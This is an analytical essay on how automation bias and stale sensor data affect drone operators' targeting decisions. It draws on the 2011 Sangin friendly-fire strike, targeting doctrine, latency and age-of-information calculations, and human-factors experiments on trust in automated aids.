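# Automation bias and stale sensor data in targeting decisions by operators of unmanned systems

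## Who makes the decision, what they see, and what automation bias means

Crews of armed drones use screens to decide whether to strike, often thousands of miles from the target. The age of the data on those screens is the time between a sensor observing something and a person using the observation. Data is stale when it is old enough that what the sensor observed may have changed in a way that matters to the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other available evidence. Stale data and automation bias are a bad combination because a display can go out of date while the equipment is working properly, and a person who expects problems to be visible has little reason to check.

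On 6 April 2011 insurgents ambushed a platoon of US Marines on a road in the Upper Sangin Valley, in southern Afghanistan. The platoon's lieutenant had sent seven people to positions about 50 yards west of the road, but walls blocked their way and they kept going west. When Marines at a patrol base 12 miles away pressed the lieutenant for positions, he reported everyone on the road or within 50 yards of it. The squad had walked through that strip, but some of its members were now more than 200 yards out, lying in a poppy field and shooting at the insurgents. The pilot of a Predator drone, watching from Nevada, saw muzzle flashes and mistook them for the enemy. The Marines at the base authorised a missile 29 minutes after the ambush began, and it killed a Marine and a Navy medic. PBS's *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* noted that these were the first known friendly-fire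 deaths from an unmanned aircraft. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which drew on the Pentagon's 381-page investigation. The investigator also faulted two sergeants for inaccurate radio reports, so the lieutenant's information was probably wrong as well as old.

### The people and their screens

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists the basic crew of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, as a pilot who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, an enlisted crew member who operates the sensors and weapons, and, when needed, a mission coordinator. The crew normally sits in the continental United States, according to another Air Force fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, and the aircraft sends its imagery over beyond-line-of-sight links. The relay adds latency, the delay between an observation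 and its appearance on the operator's screen.

A strike involves many more people than the crew. At Sangin they were at four sites besides the road, and no two groups had the same information. The pilot had a small black-and-white picture with three fuzzy figures in it. An analyst in Indiana watched the same video to catch mistakes and typed what he saw into a chat system. He had no access to the radio traffic, from which he would have learned that a strike was close. A mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California read his messages and could pass them to the crew. The Marine officers at the patrol base, who decided whether to call in a missile, had the video, radio contact with both the crew and the platoon, and maps with numbered buildings.

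The analyst first typed that the three figures were friendly, then withdrew the comment, but he stayed certain that they were firing west, away from the Marines on the road. The coordinator and the trainee thought the shots went east. The trainee asked the analyst to double-check and did not tell the crew. The chat exchange therefore never reached the pilot, though it contained evidence only seconds old that might have cast doubt on the lieutenant's report. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying strikes.

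These people look partly at live video, which is easy to mistake for the whole scene. In *Above the law*, a study of military investigations into four US and Israeli operations, Krebs (2023) points out that a drone's sensors cover only some areas for a limited time, and that whatever lies outside the frame becomes secondary. Infrared cameras work at night but lose colour, which can hide the markings of a hospital. Many feeds have no sound. Video also draws attention away from other sources. In one simulated emergency that Krebs cites, nearly all the participants missed important changes that other sources reported but the imagery did not capture.

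Map symbols are less direct evidence of what is on the ground. A symbol usually stands for a track, the system's running record of one object, with its estimated position, motion and identity. The symbol is only as reliable as the last report behind it, and the update interval, the time between one observation of an object and the next, may be seconds or much longer. A blue-force tracker is a map display of the reported positions of friendly forces, which may differ from their current positions.

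Target records are often the oldest material in use. A target record is a database entry describing what a place or object is and why it may be attacked, and it can stay there for years after its facts are out of date. Before a conflict, US Air Force planners use such databases to count and sort possible targets by function.

The last kind of material is advice from software. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends identifications, targets or actions to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. Older ones apply fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always return the same output for the same input, while newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in large volumes of data (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024).

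The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds, intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, about twice as many as in January. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in an Army corps used it to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

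Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe systems of this type as taking in data in near real time to keep a "continuously updated knowledge base". The phrase refers to when data arrives, so an update made this morning could add a report that is already a month old. In the two military processes they studied, ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, individual units kept much of the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets.

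### From detection to the last check

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides targeting into two categories. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions. Planning for that order takes about 72 hours, so the planners' initial information is about three days old by takeoff unless someone checks the target again. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for that order, and it may have to finish in minutes. Old data can enter at nearly every one of its six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

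In the find step, a sensor detects something that may be a target. Planners have already chosen where to point the sensors, based on earlier intelligence about where the enemy is likely to appear, so the crew starts with expectations. In the fix step, sensors are used to confirm the object's identity and exact position. Staff combine data from several sources in this step and can attach a new position to an identification made hours earlier.

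Tracking is supposed to be continuous. According to the doctrine, if it breaks, the fix step may have to be repeated, and possibly the find step too. This is the clearest safeguard against stale data in the sequence, but it depends on somebody noticing the break. If a vehicle drives under trees and a similar one comes out the other side, the two can look like one unbroken track.

Most of the checking and approval happens in the target step. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the likely harm to civilians, compare the target with the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and consider how the attack will affect friendly forces. Each comparison relies on information compiled earlier. The Sangin error, which concerned the position of friendly troops, entered at this step. The Marines at the base asked about positions more than once, but they asked a lieutenant who was working from bad reports,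 so repeating the question did little to make the information more current.

Who gives approval depends on the target. The joint force commander may delegate authority to the air commander, who may pass it to the operations centre. A crew attacking an unplanned target may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. For planned targets, the weapon's operator normally has authority to engage once the plan is approved.

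In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the operator. This confirmation is the last check before weapon release. The doctrine's description of the step doesn't limit how old the observation behind the confirmation can be, so an operator could in principle confirm a target by repeating an identification from the fix step. Assessment comes after the strike, so it cannot prevent harm to the people hit.

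According to the doctrine, when an armed drone finds its own target, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the crew may complete the target and engage steps without lengthy coordination. A shorter sequence means the data are newer when the crew releases the weapon, but it also leaves fewer chances to look again. Thirty-one seconds after the pilot reported muzzle flashes at Sangin, the Marines ordered the Predator crew to prepare to strike. Authorisation to fire came eight minutes after the pilot's report.

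### Automation bias and its relatives

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people affected by automation bias become less vigilant and give a system more responsibility than its designers intended. In severe cases, they trust the system over evidence that contradicts it. The paper traces the causes to the user, the design of the system and the organisation around both.

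Automation bias produces two types of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated cue, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an electronic checklist wrongly indicates that it is on fire. An omission error is failing to act or check because the automation gave no warning, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot raised no alert, even though the altimeter is in plain view. Both have close counterparts in targeting. Krebs cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who observed that a person may accept a system's positive identification of a target, or may treat the absence of a protected-site alert as approval.

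Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting automated advice that should be followed, and it often sets in after a person has seen the system make a mistake. It can do harm in war too. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system in which people's bias against the automation was the problem. Operators need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. They can generally trust a position feed that is nearly always right, but they have much less reason to trust it for a patrol whose radio has been silent for twenty minutes.

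Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some attribute it to people using the cue as a shortcut to save the mental effort of looking further, and others to overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's actual performance justifies. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the two accounts to separate a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a person follows the cue without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when an operator attacks the location of a map symbol without opening the video feed that would show an empty road. In the strong form, the person has taken in the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway, as when the operator sees the empty road but decides that the symbol must be right. The paper treats weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as a surrender of judgement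 to the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the strong form of automation bias exists, against the objection that deferring to a system with a good record can seem sensible when people are unsure of their own reading. They describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few applicants of a certain type, meets an applicant of that type, and defers to the system because it has usually been right. The officer's self-doubt does not excuse the decision, because the officer knew why the system was weak in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pathologists abandoned correct estimates for wrong computer advice in 38 of 560 cases, and gained from changing their minds in only 29. I think the loan officer is the more persuasive example, because even a person with perfectly calibrated trust will sometimes follow bad advice.

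Whether a case counts as automation bias often depends on whether the contradictory evidence was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as accessible if a person in that role could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. They exclude evidence that exists somewhere in the system but that bad design or a heavy workload puts out of practical reach. They apply this test to reports that Israeli analysts approved targets from the Lavender system, sometimes within seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify anything, they argue, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. The Predator pilot at Sangin also falls outside both forms of automation bias, because nobody had told him of the analyst's doubts. In addition, the outdated position he relied on came from a person with a radio, not from a computer.

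### Stale data as a case of overtrust

Acting on stale data looks like a special case of overtrust, in which the operator gives an old observation the trust it deserved when it was new. The data was correct when the sensor collected it. A malfunction may show up as a frozen picture or an impossible reading, but an outdated position still looks plausible. The source may also have an excellent record, which gives the operator good reason to trust it.

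Overtrust is a safer label here than automation bias, because automation bias requires that the operator have access to contrary evidence. An operator who can see that a position is twenty minutes old but treats it as current is neglecting or overriding such evidence. If the display doesn't show the position's age and no other source disagrees, the operator may still trust the position too much, but the fault then lies largely with whoever designed the display or the procedure. The distinction also affects the remedy. Teaching operators to distrust machines in general could lead to algorithm aversion, and it still wouldn't tell them which symbols on the display are out of date.

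## How sensor data grows old and how its age gets lost

Data on an operator's screen can be old because it was slow to arrive or because nothing newer has arrived. Live video is old mostly because of transmission and processing delays, and it usually runs no more than a few seconds behind. Positions on a map can be minutes old, mostly because they haven't been updated. Target records can go unchecked for years.

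### Delays between the camera and the screen

Engineers measure video delay from "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. Many published measurements come from remote driving and small civilian drones, where the picture goes through much the same steps as on a military drone but over shorter distances. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured this delay on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They put a light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor, and timed both with GPS-synchronised clocks. The camera accounted for about 120 milliseconds and the monitor for about 8. The full loop, which also included the delay between turning the remote steering wheel and the car responding, averaged about 500 milliseconds. Up to 60% of that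 came from the steering side, which leaves roughly 200 milliseconds for the picture.

Raw video is too bulky for most radio links, so a computer on the aircraft compresses it and another on the ground decompresses it. Both steps take time even when the aircraft is close. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports a video delay of about 175 milliseconds from a small drone hovering 10 metres away, mainly because of compression, decompression and a weak Wi-Fi link. Blakley (2024), in *New Tech Report*, describes tests of another drone system at Carnegie Mellon University in which decoding the video added more delay than the network did, so a faster link would have helped little.

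Published video delays often leave out the time spent in the camera and the display. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a drone using a commercial 5G network in Turkey and a private one in Norway, and measured average video delays of 77.5 and 43.1 milliseconds, timed from when the drone's software had a frame to send. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which covers a robot controlled through a headset, notes that this kind of measurement misses the time the camera takes to deliver a frame and the time the display takes to show it. If the camera in Norway were as slow as the one in Luxembourg, the true delay would be nearly four times the published one. Network tests leave out even more. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) points out that the camera's frame rate and the compression software can add substantially to the total.

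Large military drones usually also relay their signals through a satellite. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down, excluding processing time. In the NASA study *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*, Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) cite an aviation standards body's estimate that an unmanned aircraft's control link could achieve a one-way delay of 720 milliseconds by satellite, against 226 over a ground network. They warn that real satellite links can be slower. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for military drones, a range taken from a 2005 Dutch report.

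Some accounts from the drone force describe much longer delays. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, the commander of a Predator squadron says a six-second satellite delay meant that pilots near the runway had to handle take-off and landing, while crews in Nevada flew the rest of the mission. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes a New York Times report that drone video had for years arrived seconds late, which made moving targets hard to hit. Six seconds is far longer than the signal's travel time. The delay probably also includes compression, ground relays and perhaps the return trip of the pilot's command.

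Thirtyacre explains that the pilot's command goes back along the same path as the picture. If the delay is one second each way, the aircraft carries out a command based on a scene that is two seconds old, plus the pilot's reaction time.

### Why positions arrive later than pictures

Position reports travel less directly. AFCEA's *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force* describes the blue-force tracker that the US Army rushed into vehicles for Afghanistan and Iraq. Each vehicle found its position by GPS and sent it by satellite to a data fusion centre. The centre combined reports from many sources and sent the resulting picture back by satellite to every screen on the network.

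During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, troops saw their own positions appear on the map within 10 to 15 seconds, but other friendly forces' positions took several minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004). Enemy positions rarely appeared, because someone had to type them in. These differences made it harder to judge whether the map was current, because the one symbol soldiers could easily check, their own, was also the freshest.

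These figures are more than twenty years old, and newer trackers may well be faster, but combining sources still takes time. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) lists slow sensor refresh, fusion delays and poor connections between different vendors' equipment among the causes of late decisions, though it gives no figure for fusion alone. The US military had as many as nine tracking systems in Iraq, and many could not share information with one another. An official on the Army's tracker programme told AFCEA that the tracker was not a true means of telling friend from foe, because its data was not in real time.

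### How delay and waiting time add up

Network researchers have a measure for all this, called age of information. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser set it out in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012), which grew out of work on cars that broadcast safety messages to each other. Yates, Sun and colleagues, in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, define the age at time t as

age(t) = t − u(t)

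where u(t) is the time of the newest observation received so far. If a drone saw a truck at 10:00:00 and nothing later has arrived, the age at 10:00:09 is nine seconds, however quickly the original report travelled.

Between updates, the age grows by one second every second. When an update arrives the age drops, but not to zero, because the update has already spent some time on the way. A graph of age over time therefore looks like the edge of a saw. Suppose a sensor makes an observation every T seconds and each one takes d seconds to arrive. The age starts each cycle at d and climbs steadily to d + T, so

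average age = d + T/2

peak age = d + T

If sensor data arrives with a 2-second delay and updates every 10 seconds, its age averages 7 seconds and peaks at 12. The data is more than 10 seconds old a fifth of the time. An operator who has heard only that the system has "two-second latency" will think the data is much fresher than it is.

The reporting interval matters even more for devices that report infrequently. AFCEA reports that about a quarter of US special operations forces in Iraq had a beacon that sent their position every five to ten minutes. With a ten-minute interval and no delay, the position on the map would be five minutes old on average and ten minutes old just before each update.

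These two formulas assume regular updates. When updates are irregular, the average age is higher, because long gaps take up more of the operator's time than short ones. The general formula in the survey by Yates and colleagues captures this by using the average of the squared interval. With a fixed delay it becomes

average age = d + (average of T²) / (2 × average of T)

If reports arrive alternately 2 and 18 seconds apart, the interval still averages 10 seconds, but the average age of the data rises from 7 seconds to 10.2 and the peak age from 12 to 20. Losing a single report in the regular system doubles the gap to 20 seconds and raises the peak age to 22.

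Sending reports more often can leave the receiver with older information. If reports enter a network faster than it can carry them, they queue, and each one is old by the time it arrives. Yates and colleagues note that in this situation a sender can make the receiver's information fresher by reporting less often. Network capacity was limited in Iraq, where troops had to send even simple messages in pieces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

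### What can change while the data ages

Data becomes stale when the thing it describes changes, so a ten-minute-old position is still good for a bridge, but a ten-second-old one may be useless for a car. Yates and colleagues mention an earlier measure for stored copies of web pages that started counting only once the copy no longer matched the original. That measure would be ideal for targeting too, but an operator can't know when the scene changed without looking again, and has to work with estimates.

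For position, the estimate is simple. An object that was at a known point can have moved at most

distance = speed × age

After 10 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second may be 14 metres from the recorded position, and a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second may be 150 metres from it. The sensor's own error adds to the uncertainty. The area the person could be in grows with the square of the data's age, so doubling the age quadruples the area to search. The lieutenant's report at Sangin was off by about 150 yards, which a person can walk in less than two minutes.

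This is an upper limit, and people milling around a courtyard will stay well inside it. But the calculation should also include the time after the decision. If a missile takes 20 seconds to reach the target, a walker can cover another 28 metres in that time.

A change of status needs separate treatment, because a building can stay exactly where it was while the facts about it change. Take the statement "no civilians present", and suppose that people enter the building at random, on average once in 20 minutes. The chance that nobody enters during any given minute is about 95%. These chances multiply, so the chance that nobody enters in 10 minutes is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 61%. In general,

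chance that the statement has become false = 1 − exp(−age/20)

with the age in minutes. This comes to about 10% after 2 minutes, 39% after 10 and 78% after 30.

| Age of data | Distance a walker may have gone | Distance a vehicle may have gone | Chance that somebody has entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.4 m | 15 m | 0.1% |
| 10 seconds | 14 m | 150 m | 0.8% |
| 2 minutes | 168 m | 1.8 km | 10% |
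| 10 minutes | 840 m | 9 km | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 27 km | 78% |

A delay of a few seconds therefore mostly affects position. A moving vehicle can be well outside the spot shown on the screen, but the odds that somebody has walked into a quiet house barely change. Once the data is minutes old, an operator has to worry about both kinds of change.

The status formula assumes that people enter a building independently of each other and are equally likely to enter at any moment. Both assumptions are often false. Pupils arrive at a school within the same half hour, and worshippers arrive before prayers. An observation that a school was empty at 7:45 may be worthless by 8:15, even if the average rate over the day makes the risk look small. At two in the morning, the formula would exaggerate the risk. Fighting also changes people's behaviour, since a nearby strike may drive families into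 a building that a drone crew saw empty a few minutes earlier.

Groups cause a different error. If people arrive in families of four and the average is still one person every 20 minutes, a family arrives only once every 80 minutes. The chance that anyone has entered after 10 minutes falls from 39% to about 12%, but an entry would put four people at risk instead of one. The formula also ignores people leaving, so it gives the chance that somebody has gone in, not that somebody is inside now. The rate is usually a guess, too. If the true average were one entry every 5 minutes, the risk after 10 minutes would be 86%. The formula is much more useful for showing how fast confidence should fall than for clearing a strike when the result is low.

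### Frozen video and lost links

Everything so far assumes a working link. When a link fails, the computer that decodes the video gets no new frames and may leave the last good one on the screen. An operator following a truck will probably notice at once, but a frozen picture of a closed door in an empty courtyard looks the same as a live one.

Part of a picture can freeze as well. To save data, compression software sends a complete image only occasionally and otherwise sends just the changes. When some of those changes are lost, the decoder may fill the gap with the same patch from an earlier frame. A person could then cross the frozen patch unseen while the rest of the picture moves normally.

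Other readings on the display may falsely reassure the operator that the video is current. Telemetry, the data about the aircraft's own position, height and condition, often travels separately from the video. Mehmood and colleagues' private network, for example, carried the two in separate sessions. The altitude and the clock could therefore keep changing after the picture had frozen.

A recovering link can be just as misleading. If frames queue up during a 15-second outage and the software plays them in order, the picture starts moving again but runs 15 seconds late until the software skips ahead. The operator sees motion, which is normally the best sign that video is live.

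For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force, about occasions when they or the system had to intervene in automated flight. According to the pilots, stale or incorrect sensor data can be hard to notice and can hinder or even prevent the detection of threats. Pilots often detected a fault because a reading changed unexpectedly or failed to change when it should have. That method works for an altimeter during a descent, but it's little help with an image of an empty courtyard, where no change is expected. The interviews were about flying, not choosing targets, and nine people are too few to show how common the problem is.

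### How the age disappears

Systems could keep the time of each observation all the way to the operator's screen, but they drop it at several points, often because a designer wanted a simpler display or a continuous picture.

The most basic case is a symbol left at its last-known position. That is a reasonable place to show a patrol that has stopped reporting, but unless the symbol's appearance changes, an operator can't tell whether the patrol has halted or its radio has died. In Iraq in 2003, the Marine Corps had its own tracking network, which relied on line-of-sight towers, and fast-moving troops often moved out of its range. The units whose positions were changing fastest were therefore among the most likely to have old symbols.

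Software can also extrapolate, moving the symbol to where the object would be if it had kept its last speed and heading. This reduces the error on a straight road but does badly when the object changes course. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second makes a right-angle turn just after its last report. Ten seconds later, the extrapolated symbol is about 210 metres from the vehicle, whereas a symbol left at the last report would be 150 metres away. If the vehicle has turned back the way it came, the extrapolated symbol is 300 metres off. An extrapolated symbol also moves across the map just as a freshly observed one would, so the operator may not realise that the last ten seconds of movement are a prediction.

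Stale data is harder to spot in a fused track, because one symbol can combine facts of very different ages. Suppose a camera identifies a white pickup as hostile at 10:00, and radar then follows it through traffic until 10:40. The position may be only two seconds old, but the identification is 40 minutes old, because radar can't see colour or recognise the driver. If the software confused two vehicles at a junction, the hostile label is now on the wrong vehicle. A display with a single "last updated" time would probably show only the age of the position. An accurate display would show the ages of the position and the identification separately.

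Differences in delay can also corrupt sensor fusion. Doroftei and colleagues point out that each sensor in a counter-drone system has its own latency and ways of failing. Software might combine a current radar position with a three-minute-old report of the same vehicle and treat both as new. If the vehicle is moving at 15 metres per second, the two positions may be 2.7 kilometres apart, and the map could show two vehicles instead of one.

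Even when a display gives a time, it may be the wrong one. A timestamp can record when a camera took the picture, when a server received it, when an analyst finished a report or when a database stored the result, and only the first gives the true age. The drone and robot measurements described earlier understate the age by perhaps a tenth of a second, because their clocks start after the camera has produced the image. The error can reach many minutes with slower products, such as cockpit weather displays that count the age of a radar image from when a computer assembled it. In a written intelligence report, the gap between the observation and the date on the cover could be weeks.

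Wrong clocks have the same effect. Age is the difference between two times, usually taken on different machines, so if one clock is two minutes slow, the calculated age is off by two minutes. To avoid this error, Provost and colleagues used GPS receivers at both ends and got their clocks to agree to within about 13 millionths of a second.

Dates are most easily lost when data is copied. An analyst who pastes a target's name and coordinates from a database into a slide may leave out the date of the last image. The slide then carries the date it was made. When someone later types the coordinates into a planning system, the new record gets a newer date, although nobody has looked at the place again. The private slides and spreadsheets that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found make this more likely.

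Target records are the extreme case, and the record for the site of a school at Minab, in Iran, is a recent example. A video feed that stops updating may trigger an alarm, because the next frame is due within a fraction of a second. A target record has no update interval unless someone sets one, so nothing looks wrong when no one reviews it. Minor edits make this worse, because the database may mark the whole record as modified that day even if a clerk only corrects the spelling of a place name.

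The status formula also applies to records, with years in place of minutes. If buildings of a certain type change use once every 20 years on average, a record of that use has about a 10% chance of being wrong after 2 years and a 39% chance after 10. The formula is a simplification, because changes of use, like arrivals at a school, are not random, and a war can empty or convert a whole district in a month. But even by this simple estimate, if an unreviewed database held 1,000 such records, all ten years old, nearly 400 of the buildings would have changed use at least once since they were recorded.

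## Why operators treat old data as current

The best-known experiment on automation bias simulated an engine fire. An electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed the advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded from the simulation that crews gather less information as a checklist becomes more automatic, because they rely on the checklist to learn the aircraft's state instead of checking its systems.

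The percentages may come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulation that compared two electronic checklists with a paper one, using twelve airline crews. If the 1992 figures come from those crews, and the crews were split evenly, four crews used each checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost half the time.

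Later experiments were larger, though many used students. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students could have caught by glancing at the map or gauges, but they followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, the group with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84.

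### What makes people stop checking

Other tasks compete for an operator's attention. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, inspect targets through its camera and watch gauges for system failures. In quiet periods, pilots without automatic alerts caught every failure, in about 7 seconds on average. When they were busy with a target, they caught 92% and took more than 11 seconds. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in a scan, so competing tasks are not the only cause.

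A second cause is the trust operators develop in a system with a good record. Wickens and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that those with a perfectly reliable alert spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13.0% for those with no alert. Looking less was sensible because the experimenters had told the pilots that the alert never failed, but the same habit is dangerous with a feed that fails even rarely.

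People revise their trust when they find out about errors. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a memory test with advice from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 questions, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the software. Its failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it, and a failure lowered trust further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. Recent errors affect trust most, according to *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a study that used a simulated farm vehicle.

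Drone crews rarely get prompt and complete feedback on whether a displayed position was current. If a crew acts on a ten-minute-old position and the vehicle is still there, the crew will probably take that as evidence that the display is reliable. If the crew decides against a strike, nobody may ever check whether the position was right. Crews can therefore keep gaining trust in a display that has a serious weakness.

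The evidence on time pressure is less straightforward. The study of pathologists mentioned earlier, by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), tested 28 experts with and without a time limit. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the limit didn't make them abandon correct estimates for wrong computer advice more often, but their accuracy fell further when they did follow bad advice. The experiment provides little evidence about the pressure on a drone crew, because the pathologists always had the tissue image in front of them. A crew may have to move a camera or call someone on the radio to get newer evidence, and a deadline can make that impossible.

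A fourth cause is that operators hold on to a first impression despite newer evidence. This is a particular problem with stale data because the first identification is also the oldest. In Andersson and Othman's master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), 33 people supervised a simulated ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. When the vehicle stopped for a decision, its live camera showed a clear path, but in some trials the earlier drone image showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took manual control in 31.8% of these trials, compared with 7.6% when the two views agreed, even though they rated the vehicle's information as much more reliable than the drone's (5.7 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale).

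This is only moderate evidence that people keep relying on old information, because participants let the vehicle continue in about two thirds of the conflicting trials, and taking control was a cautious choice that carried no penalty. Their confusion about time is more telling. Several participants did not know when the drone image had been taken, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle, although the experimenters had used models to show them that it flew ahead.

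Finally, members of a team may each assume that someone else has checked. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simulator task. Both members of a pair were told to monitor the display, but the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. The average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. The result doesn't prove that the partners left the checking to each other, since the second member also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Skitka cites more direct evidence from a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

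Adding a second operator could leave more targets unchecked if each operator then checks less often. For example, if an operator working alone checks the age of the data for 70% of targets, 30% go unchecked. If a colleague joins and each of them independently checks only 40%, the share that nobody checks rises to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

### Misses and false alerts

An aid can miss a danger or give a false alert, and people react differently to the two errors. Researchers were unsure why, partly because a false alert is usually easier to notice than a miss. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, published in February 2026, Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable. In their experiment, 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended to make one error or the other.

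Participants' trust fell by a similar amount whether their aid tended to miss dangers or to give false alerts, but their behaviour differed. Those whose aid missed dangers followed its alerts more often, but were less willing to assume that all was well when it was silent. Those whose aid gave false alerts did the opposite. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have shown whether people look for themselves when there is no warning, which is the difference that matters most for stale data.

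Eye-tracking data from Wickens and colleagues helps explain the pattern. Pilots with an alert prone to misses spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, more than pilots with no alert. Pilots with an alert prone to false alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with a perfect alert. Both imperfect alerts were only 60% reliable. When pilots were busy, they caught 58% of failures with the alert prone to misses and 42% with the one prone to false alerts, compared with 92% unaided.

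A map that shows an old position without marking it as old makes the same kind of error as an aid that misses a danger. The 2026 experiment suggests that operators who noticed such errors would start to check more. But the experimenters made sure that participants could notice the misses, while an operator may never find out that a symbol was 20 minutes old. A display could also warn too often. If it flagged every symbol more than 30 seconds old, including bridges and parked trucks, operators would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

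### A good average can hide bad items

Operators learn how reliable a feed is as a whole, but staleness concentrates its errors in particular items. Suppose that a feed delivers 1,000 items. Of these, 900 are fresh and right 99% of the time, and 100 are old and right 60% of the time. Then

overall reliability = (900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (891 + 60) / 1,000 = 95.1%

An operator who has used the feed for months may well have learned that it is right about 95% of the time. That figure is accurate for the feed as a whole, but it is slightly too low for fresh items and far too high for old ones, which account for 40 of the 49 errors. If the errors were spread at random, the average would be a fair guide to any single item, and knowing the item's age would not help the operator.

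The feed's average reliability can also change without the operator noticing. If jamming or an overloaded network raises the number of old items from 100 to 300, the average falls to 87.3%, even though each kind of item is as reliable as before. The items used in decisions may also be unusually old. A crew with live video of a vehicle has little need for its map symbol and tends to use the symbol when the video is unavailable. If half of the items used in decisions were old, 79.5% of the items used would be right, even if the average for the whole feed were still 95.1%.

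Some evidence suggests that people judge connected systems as a whole. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones at once, and an unreliable drone reduced their trust in and use of a perfectly reliable one. Stale data raises the reverse concern, that operators will trust a few stale items because most of the others are current. That seems likely if people form a single impression of a system, but it needs to be tested separately.

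### When it is rational not to check

Relying on an aid that is usually right can be reasonable. Checking takes time, and Skitka's students did better overall with their imperfect aid than without one. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it is clearly better than people at a task and people could not verify its output, or could not do so in a reasonable time. On this view, some of what researchers call bias is a sensible use of limited attention.

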